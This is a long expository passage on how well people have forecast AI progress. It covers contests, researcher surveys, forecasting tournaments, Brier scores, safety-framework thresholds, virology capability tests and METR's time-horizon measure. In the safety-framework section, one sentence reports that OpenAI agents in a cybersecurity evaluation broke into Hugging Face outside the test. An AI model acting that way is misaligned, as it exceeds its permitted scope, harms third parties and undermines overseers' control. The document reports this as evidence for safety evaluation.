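The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019, a forecaster could have extrapolated the gain of about 15 points in roughly a year and predicted 90% around the middle of 2020, which would have been only about half a year late. But there was very little warning, and it appeared only in research papers because nobody held the contest again.

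Some experts had been right about what success would mean. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the designers that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not solve the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge. Kocijan and colleagues confirm that Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

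They also accept Hofstadter's point that solving the schemas did not show common sense. One group of researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls on a roof and the model has to work out which of the two must be "repaired", but people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Another group found that the models' accuracy dropped significantly when they scored the answers more strictly and removed such clues.

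In terms of the five explanations, this was a borrowed method backed by more data and computing power. The people who had the method were not in the competition, as was also true of the Loebner Prize, ImageNet before 2012, CASP before 2018 and computer Go before 2015. A contest's results over time reflect only the methods of those who enter, so a forecaster should also ask who is working on the problem but has not entered.

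### What five cases can support

People remember ImageNet, CASP and computer Go partly because each had a breakthrough, and this makes breakthroughs look more common than they are. Suppose ten of 100 contests have a breakthrough. If people remember eight of those ten but only five of the other 90, then eight of the 13 contests they remember had a breakthrough, and they would estimate the rate at 62% instead of 10%.

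RoboCup is less affected by this problem because it is famous for its goal. Including the Loebner Prize and the Winograd Schema Challenge helps a little, but they are also well known for particular reasons, and adding two hand-picked cases does not make the collection a random sample. Such collections tend to leave out cases like the chess ratings, which rose steadily for over 30 years and rarely feature in accounts of sudden progress.

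Even a random sample of five contests would be weak evidence about contests in general. If an explanation fitted four of the five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all contests it fits would run from 28% to over 99%.

Testing several explanations at once makes a false match likely. Suppose that three of five contests had a jump, and that each of five possible causes was present in three contests purely by chance. Any one cause would match the three jumps exactly with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability that at least one of the five would do so is:

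**1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%**

CASP's entrants and AlphaGo's designers both borrowed techniques from image recognition, so three of the breakthroughs depended on the same advance in neural networks. They are therefore weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

Five cases are more useful for refuting general claims than for proving them, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The desert races refute the claim that physical contests cannot advance quickly. ImageNet refutes the claim that a sudden advance requires a rich company, and the Winograd schemas refute the claim that a score near chance means success is many years away.

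Estimating how often progress in contests jumps would require a different kind of sample. Researchers could list every AI contest running in a given year, say 2010, and follow them all, including those that ended unnoticed.

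## How well people have forecast AI milestones

Since 2016, researchers and forecasting organisations have put hundreds of questions about AI to thousands of people. These forecasts provide far more cases than the five contests, and many of the outcomes are now known.

### Collecting forecasts

The largest surveys go to people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors and got 352 replies (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Some respondents gave the chance that an event would happen within a set number of years, while others gave the years by which its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A reported date of 2027 means the average curve reaches 50% in that year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey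 forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement, so other analysts could get different dates from the same answers.

Prediction platforms let people revise their answers until a question closes. Metaculus, one of the best known, publishes a median weighted towards recent forecasts and a second figure that gives more weight to people with good track records.

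In a forecasting tournament, a chosen group answers the same questions, sometimes for prize money. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records mostly on geopolitical questions, for a 2022 tournament. The institute now runs a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI roughly every month.

### The Brier score

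The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win at CASP in 2022. None did, so the score was (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and 10% would have scored 0.01. DeepMind did not enter that year, so the forecasters had misjudged the company's plans rather than its program's ability.

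A bad Brier score on a single question proves little about a forecaster. Someone who gives 90% to many events, and is right nine times in ten, will score 0.81 on the one in ten that don't happen but average 0.09 overall. Metaculus reports an average of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, and disputes a critic's description of this as near chance. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster whose every answer was 71% or 29% would average about the same as Metaculus, so the site's forecasts contained some information, but not much.

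### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. As few as 24 people answered some of the questions. On average, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching people at translation by 2024 and at school essays by 2026. For truck driving the date was 2027, and for surgery it was 2053.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the milestone forecasts with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. Chatbots were writing school essays in 2022, four years earlier than forecast, while folding laundry and the video game Angry Birds remained unsolved past their forecast dates.

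Many of the milestones resemble contests but often have different conditions. The survey came shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so its Go milestone required a program to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The question put Lee's total at about 50,000 games, roughly a hundredth of the number AlphaGo Zero needed. Another milestone required a program to learn to sort long lists without being given the form of the solution. People who have judged whether the milestones were met disagree about such cases, because AI systems can do the task but not in the way the question described.

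Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The predicted dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, even though AI had progressed rapidly in that period. Predicted dates then moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

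The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In 2023, survey respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, while those who estimated years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A ten-year error in a survey forecast may therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked the question.

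### The Metaculus tournament and its surprises

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 with clear outcomes by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

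The overestimates are weak evidence that AI's wider effects lagged behind its test scores. One question about computing power used a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for the site. About 70% of them did better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, but their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions. (On this scale, higher is better and an even spread scores zero.)

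An essay on the same platform, Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, reviews nine areas. It counts the video game StarCraft and programming as surprises, image generation as a partial one, and protein folding, poker and the Winograd schemas as no surprise. The last three say little about forecasting skill:

- **Protein folding:** Metaculus asked its main question after AlphaFold had already made a breakthrough look likely. AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast from CASP scores is a better test.
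- **Poker:** The question expired two years before the breakthrough, and nobody asked it again.
- **Winograd schemas:** The organisers cancelled the competitions that the questions were about.

In a clearer case, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, about 18 months before forecasters had expected such a win.

Progress on the video game Montezuma's Revenge was slower than forecast. The predicted date passed about two and a half years before the essay appeared. The best program by then came close to exploring the whole game, but it had trained on 1.2 billion frames, and the forecasting question allowed 50 million.

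### Forecasts about mathematics

Forecasters' most striking errors have been in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best score at the time was about 7%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

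Google announced that result just before the deadline, so a delay of a few days would have made the one-year forecast look much better. Steinhardt's questions also covered resistance to deliberately altered images, where progress was slightly slower than expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered four AI milestones. Three were results on tests: MATH, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to what AI systems had achieved by mid-2025, according to the institute.

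| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The experts had thought this almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.84 and 0.95 respectively, because the Brier score does not distinguish well between low probabilities when an unlikely event happens.

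Researchers' forecasts missed by even more on unsolved problems. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 27 years, or by 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 in December 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

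The institute's expert panel used an easier standard in 2025, under which AI had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but only 10% by 2027. Experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

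A forecast can also be accurate and still give little warning. On a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, the forecast was a 1% chance of this happening before July 2025. No AI system had solved one by then, so the forecast had an excellent Brier score of 0.0001, but an AI system solved one 14 months later.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

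Forecasters can do well over one year. At around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
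| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The final median forecast for FrontierMath looks remarkably accurate, but much of that accuracy came from people who answered after OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast of those who answered before its release.

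Todd reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The review includes forecasts that Todd made in August 2025 as a member of the institute's expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
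| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The task lengths are the times that skilled people would need.)

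Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. Yet the AI Digest group had expected a higher score than Todd did, and a year sooner, at 40% by the end of 2025. Its members came from a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The choice of forecasters can therefore affect the forecast as much as the difficulty of the question.

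Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, progress sped up in 2024, and Todd assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, although going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd made a different mistake in forecasting only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Test scores alone could not have shown how large that gap was.

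### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists their prediction among many early failures.

More recent examples mostly concern jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the error. AI Forecast Ledger also counts two forecasts for 2025 as missed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

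Both websites are poor evidence of how often forecasts fail. One is meant to collect failures, and the other covers the "loudest" predictions, only five of which had been settled by September 2026. Todd's broader review finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

Experts have become less confident about self-driving vehicles. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI could replace truck drivers by 2027, which has not passed yet, and those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates. Not all forecasts about robots have been too optimistic. In 2023, researchers expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km within ten years, and humanoids have already beaten the human half-marathon record.

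Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue as well as test scores, so they do not always overestimate AI's effects on the world. Even the AI Digest group, which expected rapid progress, predicted only about half the actual revenue for 2025. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The clearest overestimates were predictions that AI would replace whole occupations. Replacing an occupation requires more than good performance on the tasks that are easy to test. Radiologists, for instance, also talk to patients and other doctors.

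Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated progress also varies by period. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Most of the underestimates come from later years, when progress was unusually fast.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple extrapolation

AI experts did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and Todd ranks them the same way for the latest 18 months. One possible reason is that superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where assuming little change often works. But the experts did not do well either, and the term "expert" covers very different people. In December 2024, conference authors predicted that a Millennium-type problem would be solved in 2054. The institute's panel, which used an easier standard, put the chance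 of a solution by 2040 above 50%.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later.

None of these exercises included a simple extrapolation to compare the forecasts against, so any such comparison relies on hindsight. For FrontierMath, the result depends heavily on the starting point. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended the past year's progress by another year, either in a straight line or by multiplying the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) by the same factor again.

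| Score taken for end of 2024 | Straight line: score at end of 2026 | Constant growth in the odds: score at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, with o3 | 57% | 60% |

All four figures are closer to the actual 94% than Todd's 32%, but Todd forecast four months earlier, without the year-end score. The range from 57% to 96% also shows that there is more than one way to extend a trend.

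An extrapolation published in advance did better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models predict events. Difficulty-adjusted Brier scores improved from 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026 it judged that they probably had (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The result may not hold on other questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional forecasters on Metaculus were still beating individual AI systems in May.

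### How many independent tests?

The record contains far fewer separate surprises than you would expect from the number of questions. Steinhardt's forecasts and the 2022 tournament both include MATH, and the AI Digest survey and Todd's review both include FrontierMath. Both tests measure mathematical ability, as do the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, and the same improvements in language models raised performance on all of them. Some forecasters also overlap, since Todd was on the institute's panel.

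Statisticians have a formula for how much information related questions provide:

**equivalent number of independent questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament count as 1.6 independent ones. Twenty such questions would count as only 1.9. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but it is probably high for tests run on the same models.

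The underestimates of test scores come mainly from two bursts of progress in language models, one around 2022 and one since late 2024. Two bursts are enough reason for a forecaster to allow for faster progress than the median expert expects, but too little evidence to calculate a standard correction, such as halving the number of years each expert predicts.

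## Forecasts and tests of dangerous capabilities

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. AI developers use some test results to decide when a model needs stronger precautions, so predicting that a capability will arrive later than it does can do more harm here than in a contest. Developers can't test most of these abilities in full without causing the harm, so they test parts of the task and judge what the scores imply.

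### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what precautions they will take and when. Anthropic built its framework on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards against a model's misuse and theft if the model exceeds a certain level of capability. RoboCup's Humanoid League drafted event-triggered thresholds that work the same way, but these are numbers, such as 0.45 m/s, whereas the developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model could do in the world.

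In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would reach if it could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". No test measures that directly, and people can disagree about what counts as substantial. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as admitting that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and consists mainly of a safety roadmap, recommendations to the whole industry, and risk reports with rules for outside review.

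OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability, called Critical, is also a description. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Deciding what counts as "many" and "well-protected" takes judgement, but this threshold is easier to check than Anthropic's because researchers can set up protected systems and test a model on them.

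### How a score becomes a judgement

Developers usually start with a test that a model with the dangerous capability should pass. Failing the test is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing is weaker evidence that the model has it, because it may still be unable to do the rest of the task.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some capability. Every model with the capability would pass the test, but so would 60% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes:

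**chance of having the capability = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 29%**

The developer now knows only slightly more than before, but it has lost its best reason to feel reassured. It can run harder tests, ask outside specialists, or take the precautions without waiting for proof.

OpenAI went through these stages with GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, the company said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability and was pausing work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did.

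The final judgement came less than four weeks after the public warning. The *lead time*, the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warns of, was even shorter, because OpenAI had already built the model. Those weeks in August were the time it took to assess Astra.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This unplanned event outside the test became part of the evidence. No contest's scoring rules would allow that.

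Outside evaluators provide a limited check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR used five tasks and had ten business days of access. It did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

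### Forecasts of biological capability

The clearest forecasting miss in this area concerns the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

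The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on this test only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. In the test makers' own comparison with individual virologists, o3 scored 43.8%.

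Lack of expertise does not explain the error, since 27 of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But an expert can know how hard virology is without knowing how fast language models are improving. David Levy's and Piet Hut's forecasts for Go had the same weakness. The experts may also have been forecasting a capability that already existed. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, but few people outside the company could test it on virology before its release.

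The participants then made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial in which some people had only the internet and others could also use a language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents, who forecast the results before learning them, overestimated both how well people would do without AI and how much AI would help.

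| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches the best of five virology teams on the written test | After 2030, for most participants | By April 2025 |
| Internet-only participants who succeed at three core laboratory tasks | 12% (median) | 7% |
| Result with a language model's help, mid-2025 | 27% (median) | 5% |
| Yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% (median expert) | Open |
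| The same risk if AI matches the virologists | 1.5% (median expert) | Open, but AI has met the condition |

The written test and the trial measured different things. A model can explain why an experiment failed without giving a beginner the manual skill to repeat it. Anyone who treated the virology score as a measure of real-world help in 2025 would have overestimated the danger. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do for a beginner.

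Superforecasters predicted the trial's result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. In the institute's 2022 tournament, however, AI experts forecast AI test scores better than superforecasters did. One trial cannot establish who forecasts such results best, but caution about predicting change may help more with laboratory outcomes than with test scores.

The risk estimates in the last two rows are much harder to check. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both have nearly perfect Brier scores. Even 50 years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast, since the chance of that is 86% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 47% at 1.5%.

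The fivefold increase in the estimated risk of an epidemic may also reflect more than the test result itself. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, so when they imagined it happening by early 2026, they may have imagined AI advancing unexpectedly fast in many other ways and raised their estimates for that reason.

The forecasters thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and companies selling synthetic genetic material were legally required to screen customers and orders. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028.

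### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed maximum. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that would take a person four hours.

METR has people with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

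**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)**

The number *s* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both *s* and the horizon from each model's results. If *s* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is one hour here.

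| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
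| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, and has a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. The figure for Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

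### Extending the trend

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for AI time horizons, each based on a trend with a different start date. One-year forecasts from Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon vary widely depending on which doubling time is used.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Horizon expected in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
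| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle row came closest. The choice of starting year made a large difference, as it had for Go handicaps, and a forecaster could not have known from the data which row to trust. The comparison with Astra is also only approximate because the tasks changed.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up in progress and gave a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. A working week (about 40 hours) by November is near the top of Cotra's January range.

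One expectation for 2025 was too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. That month, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 20 minutes, which it later revised to 3.6 hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

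### Objections to the time horizon

The longest tasks have the weakest human baseline. In January, METR had 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

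For a forecaster, errors like these matter less than they seem to, because a horizon that is wrong by a constant factor only shifts the date:

**shift in date = doubling time × log₂(factor)**

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date by a little over four months. This calculation fails if the error grows with task length, which could happen if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test that possibility and asked METR for the data.

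Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the human times. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the drop to a slightly different mix of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time a task takes people. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

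Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was probably easier than it looked on the chart, because models crossed that flat stretch in those two years. The growth from one hour to a working week lies entirely beyond that stretch, so Fithian's result cannot explain the more recent pace.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. Claims that AI is improving "exponentially" therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. That is a good reason not to read a doubled horizon as doubled ability, but forecasters can still predict the horizon itself if they explain why a particular task length matters.

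### Tests and real work

A more damaging criticism, and the first in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are unlike real work. Most of METR's original tasks have answers that software can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers automatically and use the results in training.

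METR's November update therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own researchers. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year before.

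Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizon on tasks that employees gave to AI was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

If both horizons grew equally fast, a factor of 33 would mean that real work was about 18 months behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied, so the lag may be growing.

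The comparison has weaknesses. Naam estimated METR's measurements of these models from an index that combines other test scores, instead of using the measurements themselves. Some of the tasks that employees set may also be impossible, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If *s* is 1 and 15% of tasks are impossible, no model can succeed more than 85% of the time. A model's 80% horizon then falls by 75%, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%.

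OpenAI's figures suggest a longer horizon at a lower success rate. In November, the company reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, still far short of a working week. So there is a gap between tests and real work, but a single ratio exaggerates how precisely anyone knows its size.

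METR's time horizon on software tasks is better evidence about some dangers than others. Finding a security flaw resembles METR's original tasks because a program can confirm whether the flaw exists. Creating a biological threat also involves materials, manual skill and slow experiments, so the time horizon is poor evidence about it.

### Saturation within months

ImageNet remained useful as a contest for eight years, but a test of advanced AI can now become too easy much sooner. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By March, Cotra described the underlying test as nearly saturated, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap of more than a year of progress at the current doubling time.

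According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Because 100% is the maximum, the ExploitBench score gives only a lower limit on the model's ability in cybersecurity.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety thresholds because developers rely on a model's failures to rule out a dangerous capability. In the earlier calculation, the result was really reassuring only when the model failed the test. Once every model passes, the developer has to build a harder test or assume that the model has the capability.

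Harder tests require many hours of skilled work. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half for one person working full time. At the current doubling time, the horizon would grow more than thirtyfold in that time. A team could finish sooner, but it would need enough specialists willing to spend most of a week on one task.

### Elicitation and incentives

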